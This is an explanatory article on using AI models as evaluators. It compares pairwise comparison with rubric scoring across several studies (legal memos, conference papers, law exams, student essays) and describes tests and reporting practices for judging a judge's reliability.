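Four of these five judges did worse than chance with the rubric. GPT-5.4 did so because of the rubric's deductions for invented facts, irrelevant material and other faults.

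| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent texts earned the most points but lost so many that they had the lowest total. Length probably contributed, since the prompt called for a count of each fault and an excellent text was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. The excellent texts lost only 1.6 times as many points as the intermediate ones, so they lost fewer points per page.

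Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's pooled rubric scores put 64 of the 90 pairs of levels in the right order, up from 33 and the same number as its pooled comparisons. So for this judge, the whole advantage of comparison in the pooled rankings came from the way the rubric subtracted points. The deductions don't explain the lawyers' results, because removing them raised the lawyers' figure only from 51 pairs to about 54.

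### Longer texts or better texts

The higher-level text was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' original comparisons, so a judge that always picked the longer text would have beaten every lawyer and every AI judge, including Claude Opus 4.8 at 89%. These pairs therefore can't show whether a judge's choices depended on the quality of the legal work or on its length.

To separate the two, Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths. They kept the excellent text and had the model write a new version of the intermediate one that was longer than the excellent text by about as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent text had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 such pairs, each based on a pair they had judged before.

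| Excellent text compared with | Pairs | Excellent preferred, original lengths | Excellent preferred, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both together | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The lawyers usually preferred the excellent text when it was longer and usually rejected it when it was shorter. To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps a text exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else, in percentage points, then:

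- 50 + Q + L = 70.3 with the original lengths
- 50 + Q − L = 43.7 with the lengths reversed

Half the difference between the two results gives L = 13.3, and their average minus 50 gives Q = 7.0. Length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. Under the model, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent text 57% of the time if the texts had been equally long. Pooling 17 verdicts of that accuracy would give the right order about 72% of the time, rather than 93%.

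The share not associated with length is estimated at 34%, but because only 12 lawyers took part, the data are compatible with anything from 6% to 57%.

Yang and colleagues are right not to call the length effect a bias. A longer memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one omits, and a lawyer who prefers it for that reason is judging substance. The rewriting may also have changed more than length. An intermediate text that grew from 1,000 words to 3,000 may have become more useful, in which case the lawyers were right to change their minds.

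One result in the original data suggests that the lawyers used a rule of thumb, responding mainly to which text was longer rather than how much longer it was. They preferred the higher-level text 64% of the time when the lengths were closest and 66% when they were furthest apart. If they had been rewarding the extra analysis in longer texts, a gap of a thousand words or more should usually have mattered more than a gap of a few hundred.

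The study reversed the lengths only for the lawyers' comparisons, so the effect of length on their rubric scores and on the AI judges is unknown. Long texts may also score higher on a completeness rubric. Subtracting the length effect from comparison alone therefore would not show that its lead over the rubric has nearly vanished.

### Did rubrics fail, or only these rubrics?

When lawyers scored texts from two levels on the same criterion, they gave both texts the same points about three quarters of the time. When the points differed, the higher-level text got more only 53% to 57% of the time. Total scores varied between texts and were not all bunched at the top, but the differences had little to do with the intended levels.

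A likely reason is the content of the criteria. In a sample of five rubrics with 84 criteria, four fifths concerned the six qualities that defined the levels, but most of these were about completeness. A criterion such as "mentions the notice period" can't distinguish between two memos that both mention it, even if only one explains what happens when the client misses the deadline.

Some of the rubrics were also very short, with the number of criteria per task ranging from 2 to 26. Half of the 16 rubrics for transactional work had seven criteria or fewer, while all 14 rubrics for litigation had at least eight. The lawyers' pooled rubric scores had a rank correlation of −0.09 with the intended order on the transactional tasks and 0.43 on the litigation tasks. The two kinds of work differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that longer rubrics would have done better.

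Nagl objects that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers, and that the quality levels were artificial because all six qualities rose and fell together. Real answers differ in which issues they treat, and rubrics record these differences well. Yang and colleagues tested part of this objection by generating texts that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs of these texts and favored the one with the higher average level 58% of the time when comparing the two texts directly and 45% of the time when scoring by rubric. Mixing the qualities therefore made little difference, although this test used the same rubrics and only one judge.

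The levels are also open to question. An attorney with over 30 years' experience reviewed the method for creating them, and GPT-5.4 could tell them apart when it compared texts in pairs, but that check used one of the two formats being tested. The most experienced lawyers in the study, seven people with at least 20 years in practice, were the least successful at identifying the levels. They preferred the higher-level text 56% of the time when comparing and 51% when scoring. Perhaps they were less careful, or perhaps an "excellent" text according to Claude is not always what a senior lawyer wants.

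This is good evidence against the supplied rubrics and much weaker evidence against rubrics in general. Yang and colleagues have released the texts and judgments, so anyone can write a better rubric for the same 30 tasks and see how much the gap narrows.

### Eleven thousand conference papers

The legal study tested only whether a format put texts in the right order. Many uses of a judge also require a decision, such as whether an essay passes or a paper deserves acceptance. That decision depends both on whether better texts get higher scores and on where the scores fall relative to the pass mark.

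In the earlier example of three exam scripts, the judge's scores were in the right order but three points too high, so one script passed that should have failed. Raising the pass mark by three points would make every decision right without changing the judge.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found this problem when they tested submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. They began with 232 papers, chosen to cover the range of human reviewers' scores. GPT-4o-mini read only each paper's title and abstract. In one condition, it scored each paper from 1 to 10. In another, it compared papers in pairs, and a program converted 1,160 verdicts into Elo ratings. Papers with an average reviewer score below 6 counted as weak, and the same cutoff applied to the judge.

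| | Direct scores | Elo from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with reviewers' scores | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Weak papers that the judge also placed below 6 | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| Correct accept or reject decisions | 42.2% | 64.2% |

The two formats ordered the papers about equally well. Their correlations differed by 0.012, far less than the margin of error of about 0.14. But comparison looks much better at catching weak papers, because 97% of the direct scores fell between 6 and 8.

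Elo's success with the pass mark is due in large part to how its ratings were converted to scores. Elo ratings don't naturally correspond to a 10-point scale, so Huang and Zhou gave the lowest-rated paper a 1 and the highest-rated paper a 10, and placed the others in between. This spreads the papers over the whole scale whatever their quality. If the conference had received only excellent papers, the weakest would still have scored 1.

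### Resetting the pass mark

Huang and Zhou then ran the main methods on all 11,513 submissions that had reviewer scores. Direct scoring now caught only 0.5% of the weak papers. To compare only how well the methods ordered the papers, they set each method's pass mark so that it rejected 59.5% of them, the share that reviewers had scored below 6. Moving the pass mark doesn't change the order of the papers. The table shows each method's agreement with the reviewers' decisions in Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level.

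| | Pass mark of 6 | Pass mark reset for each method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Elo from comparisons | 0.076 | 0.079 |

With the pass mark reset, direct scoring moved ahead of comparison. The lead was small but larger than its margin of error. Direct scoring also needed only three calls per paper, compared with 12.5 for comparison.

A separate test on the 232 papers allowed each format five calls per paper. The average of five direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.482 with the reviewers' scores, compared with 0.410 for Elo. With reset pass marks, kappa was 0.296 for the averaged scores and 0.225 for Elo. Averaging probably helped partly by breaking ties. In the single-run test, 87 of the 232 papers tied for the highest score, so the scores could not identify the best 20.

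The reset relies on knowing how many papers the reviewers would reject. A conference could estimate this from earlier years, but the estimate would be wrong if the quality of submissions changed. Pairwise comparison has the same problem, since its ratings are only relative.

Neither format was accurate enough to use for accepting or rejecting papers. On the full set, no method at any pass mark tested was right more often than simply rejecting every paper. A single human reviewer, measured against the average of the others, reached a kappa of 0.341, about three times the best AI result.

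GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and an abstract leaves out most of what reviewers look for, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models could review papers. The comparison arm was also handicapped because Huang and Zhou updated the Elo ratings one match at a time. They acknowledge that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the same verdicts would have been stronger. With any model, though, a judge whose scores bunch above the pass mark will look useless until someone moves the mark.

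The best format depended on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, showing the judge five papers at once and having it score each one worked best, with a correlation of 0.338. With Llama 3.3 70B, no method exceeded 0.140. Changing the model affected the correlations at least as much as changing the format.

It also depended on the standard. For 126 of the papers, Huang and Zhou measured how well the results tracked later citations.

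| | Rank correlation with citations |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers' scores | 0.568 |
| Scoring five papers together | 0.380 |
| Elo from comparisons | 0.308 |
| Direct scores | 0.238 |

Here comparison did better than direct scoring, and scoring papers in groups did better than both. Only group scoring still tracked citations after a statistical adjustment for the reviewers' scores. It may therefore capture something that the reviewers' scores don't, but the sample is small and comes from one conference. Group scoring is a possible middle way between the two formats, since the judge can compare texts but still gives each one a score.

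### Law exams

The law-exam results come closest to isolating the effect of format, because the judge had the same criteria in both formats. According to Nagl's survey, Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four American law-school finals.

With only a basic prompt, the model's grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.66 to 0.80, depending on the exam. With the professor's rubric, the correlations rose to between 0.78 and 0.93. Using the rubric to compare scripts in pairs did no better than using it to score them one at a time. Asking for a separate score on each element of the rubric didn't help either.

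The rubric therefore mattered, but the number of texts in the prompt did not. One would expect this if the main difficulty in grading an exam is knowing what the professor was looking for. The judge may notice an issue in a second exam answer that the first one missed, but a good rubric already lists such issues.

These correlations measure how closely the model's ranking of the answers matches the professor's, not whether the grades themselves match. The professor's grades are also an imperfect standard. When a professor regraded one of the questions, the two sets of human grades were closer to each other than to the model's, although the difference was not statistically significant.

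A rubric doesn't always help so much. Nagl cites a study of German law exams that measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes an error of two grades four times as heavily as an error of one. Giving GPT-5 the grading scheme and a sample solution raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. The study had only 87 scripts, too few to show how general either result is.

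### Student essays

On essays, comparison tracked quality better than rubric scoring, even though the judge had a rubric in both formats. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) tested five models from 2024 or earlier on two collections of essays with human scores. For each comparison, the judge read two essays and the rubric, explained its reasoning, and chose the better essay or called a tie. It saw each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

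A small neural network then learned to score essays from 5,000 such verdicts. It took a list of numbers representing an essay's text and learned to produce scores whose differences predicted the verdicts under the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows agreement with the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, for the first collection of American student essays on eight topics. The trait method scores several aspects of an essay separately and combines them.

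| Judge | One direct score | Scores by trait | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.429 | 0.511 | 0.617 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.315 | 0.346 | 0.635 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.426 | 0.485 | 0.630 |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.653 |

Comparison was best for every judge, and it made the small models about as accurate as GPT-4o. On the second collection, essays by people taking an English-language test, comparison was again best for every judge except Mistral-7B, which reached 0.594 with scores by trait and 0.536 with comparison. Mistral's verdicts changed on 51% of pairs when the essays swapped places, so many of its comparisons contained little information.

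The gains are large, but three features of the design make it hard to credit them to comparison itself. The first is how the comparison results were converted to scores. Quadratic weighted kappa depends on how close each score is to the human one, not just on the order of the essays. Shibata and Miyamura stretched the comparison results so that the worst essay got the lowest possible score and the best got the highest. On a scale from 1 to 6, an essay halfway between the two would get 3.5. This works well if the human scores cover most of the scale, as they are likely to in a large and varied collection. The direct scores were not adjusted in this way, and Huang and Zhou's results show how much an adjustment can matter.

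The neural network also gives pairwise comparison an advantage. Because it works from the text of the essays, it can learn which kinds of essays tend to win and use the verdicts on similar essays to score each one. Nobody trained a similar network on the direct scores, though doing so might have removed noise there too.

The comparison method also used far more judgments. It took 10,000 calls to judge 5,000 pairs in both orders, while direct scoring took one call per essay. A fairer test would average several direct scores for each essay and rescale them to the same range before measuring agreement. The essay study does show that comparing essays and rescaling the results is a much better way to use a weak model than taking its first score unchanged.

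### Why the results disagree

The four studies differ in more than the texts they used.

| Study | Criteria when scoring | Criteria when comparing | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, legal work | Detailed rubric | None | Ordering | Comparison much better |
| Huang and Zhou, papers | General criteria | General criteria | Ordering and decisions | Equal ordering, and scores slightly better after the reset |
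| Cope and colleagues, law exams | Professor's rubric | Professor's rubric | Ordering | No difference |
| Shibata and Miyamura, essays | Rubric | Rubric | Closeness to human scores | Comparison much better |

In the table, only the legal study shows a large difference in ordering, and it is also the only one that changed the criteria along with the format. Where the criteria stayed the same and the measure was ordering, the two formats did about equally well. This suggests the rubric was the main reason for the gap in the legal study, although the length preference may also be stronger when a judge sees two texts side by side.

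How much a rubric can capture depends on the task. A law professor who writes an exam question knows which issues it contains and can list them in a rubric, and students differ in how many they find. The texts in the legal study all came from one capable model, which probably found most of the obvious points at every level, so the remaining differences were in depth and judgment. Those are harder to put on a checklist, which gives an overall comparison an advantage.

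The size of the quality differences also matters. In the sample of 232 papers, the Elo ratings put 64.5% of all pairs in the same order as the reviewers, but over 75% of pairs that were at least four points apart. Most real submissions are much closer in quality than the papers in that sample, which is why agreement between Elo's decisions and the reviewers' fell from 0.267 to 0.076 when Huang and Zhou moved to the full set with the same model and method. A format that looks good on texts of clearly different quality may be nearly useless for choosing among similar ones.

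A study that tests only pairwise comparison can't show which format tracks quality better. In *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Braun and Forell (2026) asked 20 researchers to rank machine-written profiles of their own expertise. Elo ratings from five AI judges' comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the researchers' rankings. That is a strong result, but the judges didn't score the profiles, and scores might have done just as well.

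Comparison sometimes orders texts better for reasons other than a bad rubric. In the earlier studies of chat answers, judges comparing pairs distinguished answers that had received the same score, and comparison still ordered answers slightly better even when the scores were probability-weighted averages. This advantage is most likely when the texts are close in quality, the scores are coarse and nobody can say in advance what a good answer contains. When someone can, a good rubric improves the judge's ordering more than a second text does.

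## How to test a judge before relying on it

Which format works better depends on the judge, the criteria and the texts, so a developer has to test each judge on the kind of work it will assess. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as the model together with the prompt template, the rubric, the settings, the serving software and the program that reads the verdict. Changing any of these makes a new judge, which needs its own test.

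### Six checks, cheapest first

The first three checks in the table need no information about which text is better. The next two need someone to confirm what each edit changed, and the last needs human ratings.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt | Noise between runs | Any bias that is the same on every run |
| Swap the two texts, or shuffle the rubric's options | Position bias | Biases unrelated to order, such as a preference for length |
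| Reword the instruction | Verdicts that depend on the wording | Errors that occur with every wording |
| Make edits that should change the verdict | A judge that overlooks real differences | A judge that changes its verdict after any edit |
| Make edits that should not change the verdict | A judge that reacts to tone or formatting | A judge that never changes its verdict |
| Compare the judge with people | Mistakes that people notice | Mistakes that people share |

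Before running any of these tests, a developer should count the judge's outputs that the program can't read. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 210 short science answers against checklists of ten criteria. At a pass mark of five, its decisions were right for 93% of the 180 answers with readable output. If the other 30 count as errors, accuracy falls to 80%.

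Norman and colleagues recommend running the judge at least three times at temperature 0 with caching turned off. Even if the verdict is the same each time, the reasoning behind it may change. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tested judges that check whether a text follows instructions, and for tasks such as counting words, their reasoning was consistent across runs as little as 19% of the time. A judge might count 212 words on one run and 187 on the next, and both times correctly report that the text exceeds a limit of 150. If the limit were 200, those counts would lead to opposite verdicts. The paper sensibly recommends using ordinary code for such checks.

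Rewording the instruction a few times can reveal that a judge's scores depend on the wording, but it can't measure precisely how much. *Three Ways* simulated studies with 210 answers and three wordings each, in which the wording contributed a variance of 0.175 to the scores. Estimates of that variance from individual studies had a standard deviation of 0.183, larger than the variance itself.

The simplest way to test a pairwise judge is to show it two identical answers, where the only correct verdict is a tie. Usami and colleagues did this with two Qwen judges on 102 questions. They also showed the judges pairs in which one answer was better, and counted a tie on those pairs as a miss. They tried both a neutral and a strict prompt.

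| Judge | Picked a winner between identical answers, either prompt | Picked the better answer, neutral prompt | Picked the better answer, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 82% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 87% | 79% |

Results on the identical pairs showed no difference between the prompts, although the strict one made both judges worse at finding the better answer. An earlier test with constructed answers suggests why. There, the strict prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from picking winners between equally good answers, which it had done 26% of the time. But it also led the judge to call ties when one answer met one more requirement than the other, which lowered its success rate on those pairs from 94% to 50%.

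### Steadiness and sensitivity

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plots each judge on two axes. Steadiness is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of real changes that alter it. A judge that always gives the same score is useless, but its steadiness is 100% and its sensitivity is 0%. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has a steadiness of 0% and a sensitivity of 100%. Averaging the two numbers would give both judges 50%, so the paper reports them separately.

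The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports "The drug may reduce fever in adults." One kind of edit widened the claim's scope, as in "The drug may reduce fever in adults and children." Another strengthened its commitment, as in "The drug reduces fever in adults." Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, register or clause order.

Three people labeled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept the 342 pairs where the majority agreed with the intended effect and the type of edit was clear enough for people to label consistently.

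Comparing judges by sensitivity alone is unfair, because a judge can become more sensitive by changing its verdict more readily. Suppose judge A changes its verdict on 60% of real changes and 30% of irrelevant edits, while judge B does so on 40% and 5%. A looks more sensitive, but if we loosened B's cutoff until it also reacted to 30% of irrelevant edits, B might catch 75% of real changes, which would make it the better judge.

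Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade and chose a cutoff for converting the grades into verdicts, aiming for at least 90% steadiness.

| Judge | Steadiness | Sensitivity, all real changes | Sensitivity, wider scope | Sensitivity, stronger commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 56% | 63% | 50% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 91% | 45% | 47% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 41% | 47% | 35% |
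| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91% | 25% | 36% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 98% | 17% | 24% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98% | 9% | 10% | 9% |

On average, the judges were steady 95% of the time but detected only 32% of real changes. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed their verdicts 21% of the time, while strengthening a quantifier, such as replacing "some" with "all", changed them 45% of the time.

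The matching is only approximate, since steadiness ranges from 91% to 98%. GLM-4.7-Flash's grades allowed only two distinct cutoffs, so its low sensitivity may partly reflect coarse grading. All seven judges are small or low-cost models, and stronger ones may do much better, though Chen and colleagues deny that the result comes from testing weak judges. The steadiness figures are probably too high as a general guide because they exclude the edits that made sentences longer, and length is one of the features most likely to sway a judge. The researchers dropped those edits because the annotators disagreed about whether they changed the claim.

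Developers can adapt the method to other work. To test a judge of legal memos, for example, they could delete an important exception from some memos and change only the headings in others.

### Coefficients that describe the texts, not the judge

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to use a reliability coefficient that needs none. Educational testing has several, and *Three Ways* shows how they can mislead. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the criteria on a checklist separate strong answers from weak ones:

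KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / V)

Here K is the number of criteria, p is the share of answers that meet a given criterion, and V is the variance of the total scores. The sum runs over all the criteria.

Suppose a judge makes no mistakes and grades two sets of four answers on criteria a, b, c and d.

| | Wide set: criteria met | Wide set: total | Narrow set: criteria met | Narrow set: total |
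|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | none | 0 | a | 1 |
| Answer 2 | a | 1 | b | 1 |
| Answer 3 | b, c, d | 3 | a, c, d | 3 |
| Answer 4 | a, b, c, d | 4 | b, c, d | 3 |

In both sets, half the answers meet each criterion, so each p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the sum is 1. The totals have a variance of 2.5 in the wide set and 1 in the narrow set. KR-20 is 4/3 × (1 − 1/2.5) = 0.8 for the wide set and 4/3 × (1 − 1/1) = 0 for the narrow one. The judge is perfect in both cases, so the difference in KR-20 comes only from the range of the answers.

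The same thing happened in a simulation with a judge that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.01 when the answers had the same expected quality and 0.68 when their quality varied widely.

The author had decided which criteria each of the real science answers would meet, so the correct verdicts were known and each statistic could also be computed for an error-free judge. The last three rows use a pass mark of five.

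| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Error-free judge |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of correct pass/fail decisions | 0.928 | 1.000 |

The error-free judge scored worse than Haiku on two of the borrowed statistics. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability of being right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the criteria as a sample from a larger pool, so it counts chance differences in which criteria are on the checklist as error. That is reasonable for an exam board that writes new questions every year, but not for a developer who keeps using the same checklist.

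A fixed reliability cutoff can also mislead, because a good judge could fall below it when the texts it scored were similar. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) usefully tests judges across reworded prompts before comparing them with people, but it takes a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model may be unfit to judge.

Separate error rates for met and unmet criteria are more useful. Haiku marked 10.4% of unmet criteria as met and only 0.1% of met criteria as unmet, so it was clearly too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer can see which items to rewrite.

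### Agreement with people

A judge's rate of agreement with people should be compared with at least two baselines, the rate expected by chance and the rate at which people agree with one another. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google's warning that a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the test answers are good. If 95 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time but catches none of the bad answers, and its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.

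How a test handles ties also affects its results. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement, their explanation for such gaps, would account for only part of this one. With three equally common verdicts, correcting for chance would lower 85% to (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. The rest probably arises because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them.

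Another useful test is to compare the judge with simple programs that use only surface features, such as length and punctuation. Chen and colleagues trained such programs to predict benchmark labels, and the programs matched 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench and 62% of the labels in RewardBench. A judge that does no better on the same pairs has not shown that it can assess their content.

A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench by kappa but 20th on JudgeBench.

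### Can the judge replace a human rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. The test needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ana is the rater left out. Out of 100 items, the judge agrees with the other raters more closely than Ana does on 20, Ana agrees more closely on 25, and they tie on 55. The judge is then at least as good as Ana on 75% of items, and Ana is at least as good as the judge on 80%.

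Because judges are cheaper than people, the test allows the judge to trail a rater by a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge trails Ana by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.067. If Ana is an expert, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.067 = −2.2, which is significant before the correction for testing several raters, so the judge wins against her. If she is a crowd worker, the statistic is −0.7 and the judge doesn't win. The judge passes overall if it wins against at least half the raters.

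A judge can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. The margin is widest when the judge replaces experts, which makes sense if cost is the main concern but not if the experts were there to catch serious mistakes.

Six models took the test on ten datasets. With plain prompts, almost all passed on four datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, where raters compare conversations, or on SummEval, where they score summaries. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro pass on SummEval. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the examples brought the models' scores closer to the human distribution, so the models may have failed at first because of how they used the scale.

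The failures on MT-Bench are harder to interpret. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict on 68% of items, and pairs of human experts agreed with each other on 66%. But each item had only about two raters, so GPT-4o may have failed for lack of data.

The original test needs the same people to rate many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by 0.04. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, agreement falls by less than the allowed amount.

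Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each could use its best prompt. The second figure is somewhat too high because the researchers found the best prompts on the same data. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

On one image dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

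Passing the test is weak evidence that a judge is reliable when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Human agreement on which chatbot answer was better reached 0.28 in one dataset, but agreement on preferences between generated images, videos or speech clips never exceeded 0.12.

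### Estimating a win rate from a cheap judge

A judge that isn't good enough to replace people can still reduce the number of human labels needed. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, describes a method for estimating how often model A's answers beat model B's:

1. A cheap judge scores both models' answers to every prompt, and a program subtracts B's score from A's.
2. People compare the answers to a small sample of the prompts.
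3. A curve fitted to that sample converts each score gap into the chance that people would prefer A's answer.
4. The average of these chances over all the prompts is the estimated win rate.

The curve can be 1 / (1 + exp(−βD)), where D is the score gap and β measures how informative the gaps are. In Sood's data, with scores from 0 to 1, β was 4.26. A gap of 0.2 then means a 70% chance of winning, and a gap of 0.1 means 60%.

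Suppose the judge scores A ahead by 0.2 on 400 prompts, B ahead by 0.1 on 200, and the two tied on the other 400. Counting ties as half, A's raw win rate is 60%. If we instead use A's estimated win rate in each group (70% where A leads, 50% for ties and 40% where B leads), the result is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 56%. This is lower than the raw rate because the judge's narrow leads are often wrong.

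This curve always turns a tied score into a 50% chance that people prefer A. If people prefer A on most of the tied prompts, the estimate will be too low, so a developer should check the tied prompts in the labeled sample. The sample must also resemble the full set of prompts, and the margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the curve.

Sood tried the curve on a public dataset where GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge and GPT-5, not people, supplied the reference labels. The judge's scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39, but when two answers had different scores, the judge ranked them in the same order as GPT-5 in 74% of cases. Sood concludes that the judge is better for comparing answers than for measuring their quality.

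There is little evidence for that. The judge never compared two answers directly, so both figures come from the same absolute scores. For answers to the same prompt, Sood reports 85% accuracy, but on only 26 comparisons, excluding ties. The judge was right on all 18 that involved a deliberately unhelpful model, but on only 4 of the other 8. The method is sound, but this dataset doesn't show that the judge can tell apart models of similar quality.

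### What to report

A report of results in either format should state the exact model version, the full prompt and settings, the dates of the runs, and how many outputs were unreadable. It should also say who supplied the reference labels and how well those people agreed with one another. It should give separate results for each type of task. In a larger test by Usami and colleagues, a judge with the strict prompt met the overall target but picked the better answer on only 38% of questions about following precise instructions.

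The rest depends on the format.

| Pairwise comparison | Absolute scoring |
|---|---|
| Whether the judge saw both orders, and how often it picked each slot twice | The scale, the description of each level, and whether the order of the options varied |
| Whether the judge could call ties, how often it did, and how the analysis counted them | The distribution of scores, including the share at the most common score |
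| How often the judge picked a winner between identical texts | How often scores changed when the same text was scored again |
| How often it picked a text known to be better | How much scores fell when an edit introduced a real flaw |
| Win rates with the opponents named, and any correction from human labels | The pass mark, with the rates of wrong passes and wrong failures |
| Agreement with people, with and without ties | Agreement with people on the scores themselves, not only on the ranking |

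A rubric report should also state whether a program added up the points or the judge chose the total. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that many widely used judges don't faithfully follow the scoring scheme they are given, so a judge's overall verdict may not match its scores on the individual criteria. Anyone who reports a reliability coefficient should also give the spread of the texts' scores and, where correct labels exist, the coefficient an error-free judge would get.

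Norman and colleagues point out that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. A developer can detect these updates by having the judge score or compare the same set of texts at regular intervals.

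## What the choice means for leaderboards, training, monitoring and research judging

The most important of these tests depends on how the developer will use the judgments. A leaderboard has to put models in the right order, while monitoring depends on choosing the right cutoff. A training reward has to stay accurate while a model learns to raise it. Research proposals often have no correct ranking to test the judge against.

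### Leaderboards

A leaderboard only has to rank models, and pairwise comparison does that without a scale or a pass mark. It can also separate two good answers that would each get a 9 out of 10, which matters when the leading models are close in quality.

It takes many prompts to tell apart two models of similar quality. If one model's true win rate against another is 52%, it takes about 2,400 independent verdicts to reduce the margin of error to 2 percentage points.

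Collecting more verdicts from the same judge reduces noise but not bias. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A always sounds more assertive, and the judge picks the assertive answer 60% of the time. A will win about 60% of comparisons, give or take 10 points with 100 prompts and 1 point with 10,000, so the larger test makes a wrong result look certain. Adding a second judge helps only if it doesn't share the preference. An operator with the budget for another 10,000 verdicts would often do better to spend it on a few hundred human comparisons and use them to correct the win rates, as in Sood's method.

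The operator should also compare each model with several others, since a ranking based on a single baseline can depend on which baseline is chosen. A model can rank first and still not be good enough for a buyer's particular job. To check this, the operator can include reference answers that the buyer's staff would consider just good enough.

### Judgments as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for good outputs, and the model learns to produce more like them. For many math and coding problems, a program can set the reward by checking the answer. For essays or advice, the reward often comes from people or an AI judge. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback but introduces position bias and self-preference.

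To turn pairwise verdicts into rewards, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a number, so that the differences between the numbers predict the verdicts. The main model then learns to write answers that get high numbers. Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the main model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the rejected one less so. Pan and colleagues describe it as efficient and stable, but its pairs are fixed, so they become outdated as the model changes.

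With rubric rewards, the judge scores each answer against written criteria. In one common method, the model answers the same prompt several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose the judge gives four answers 5, 7, 7 and 9 points out of 10. The average is 7, so training reinforces the 9-point answer and discourages the 5-point one.

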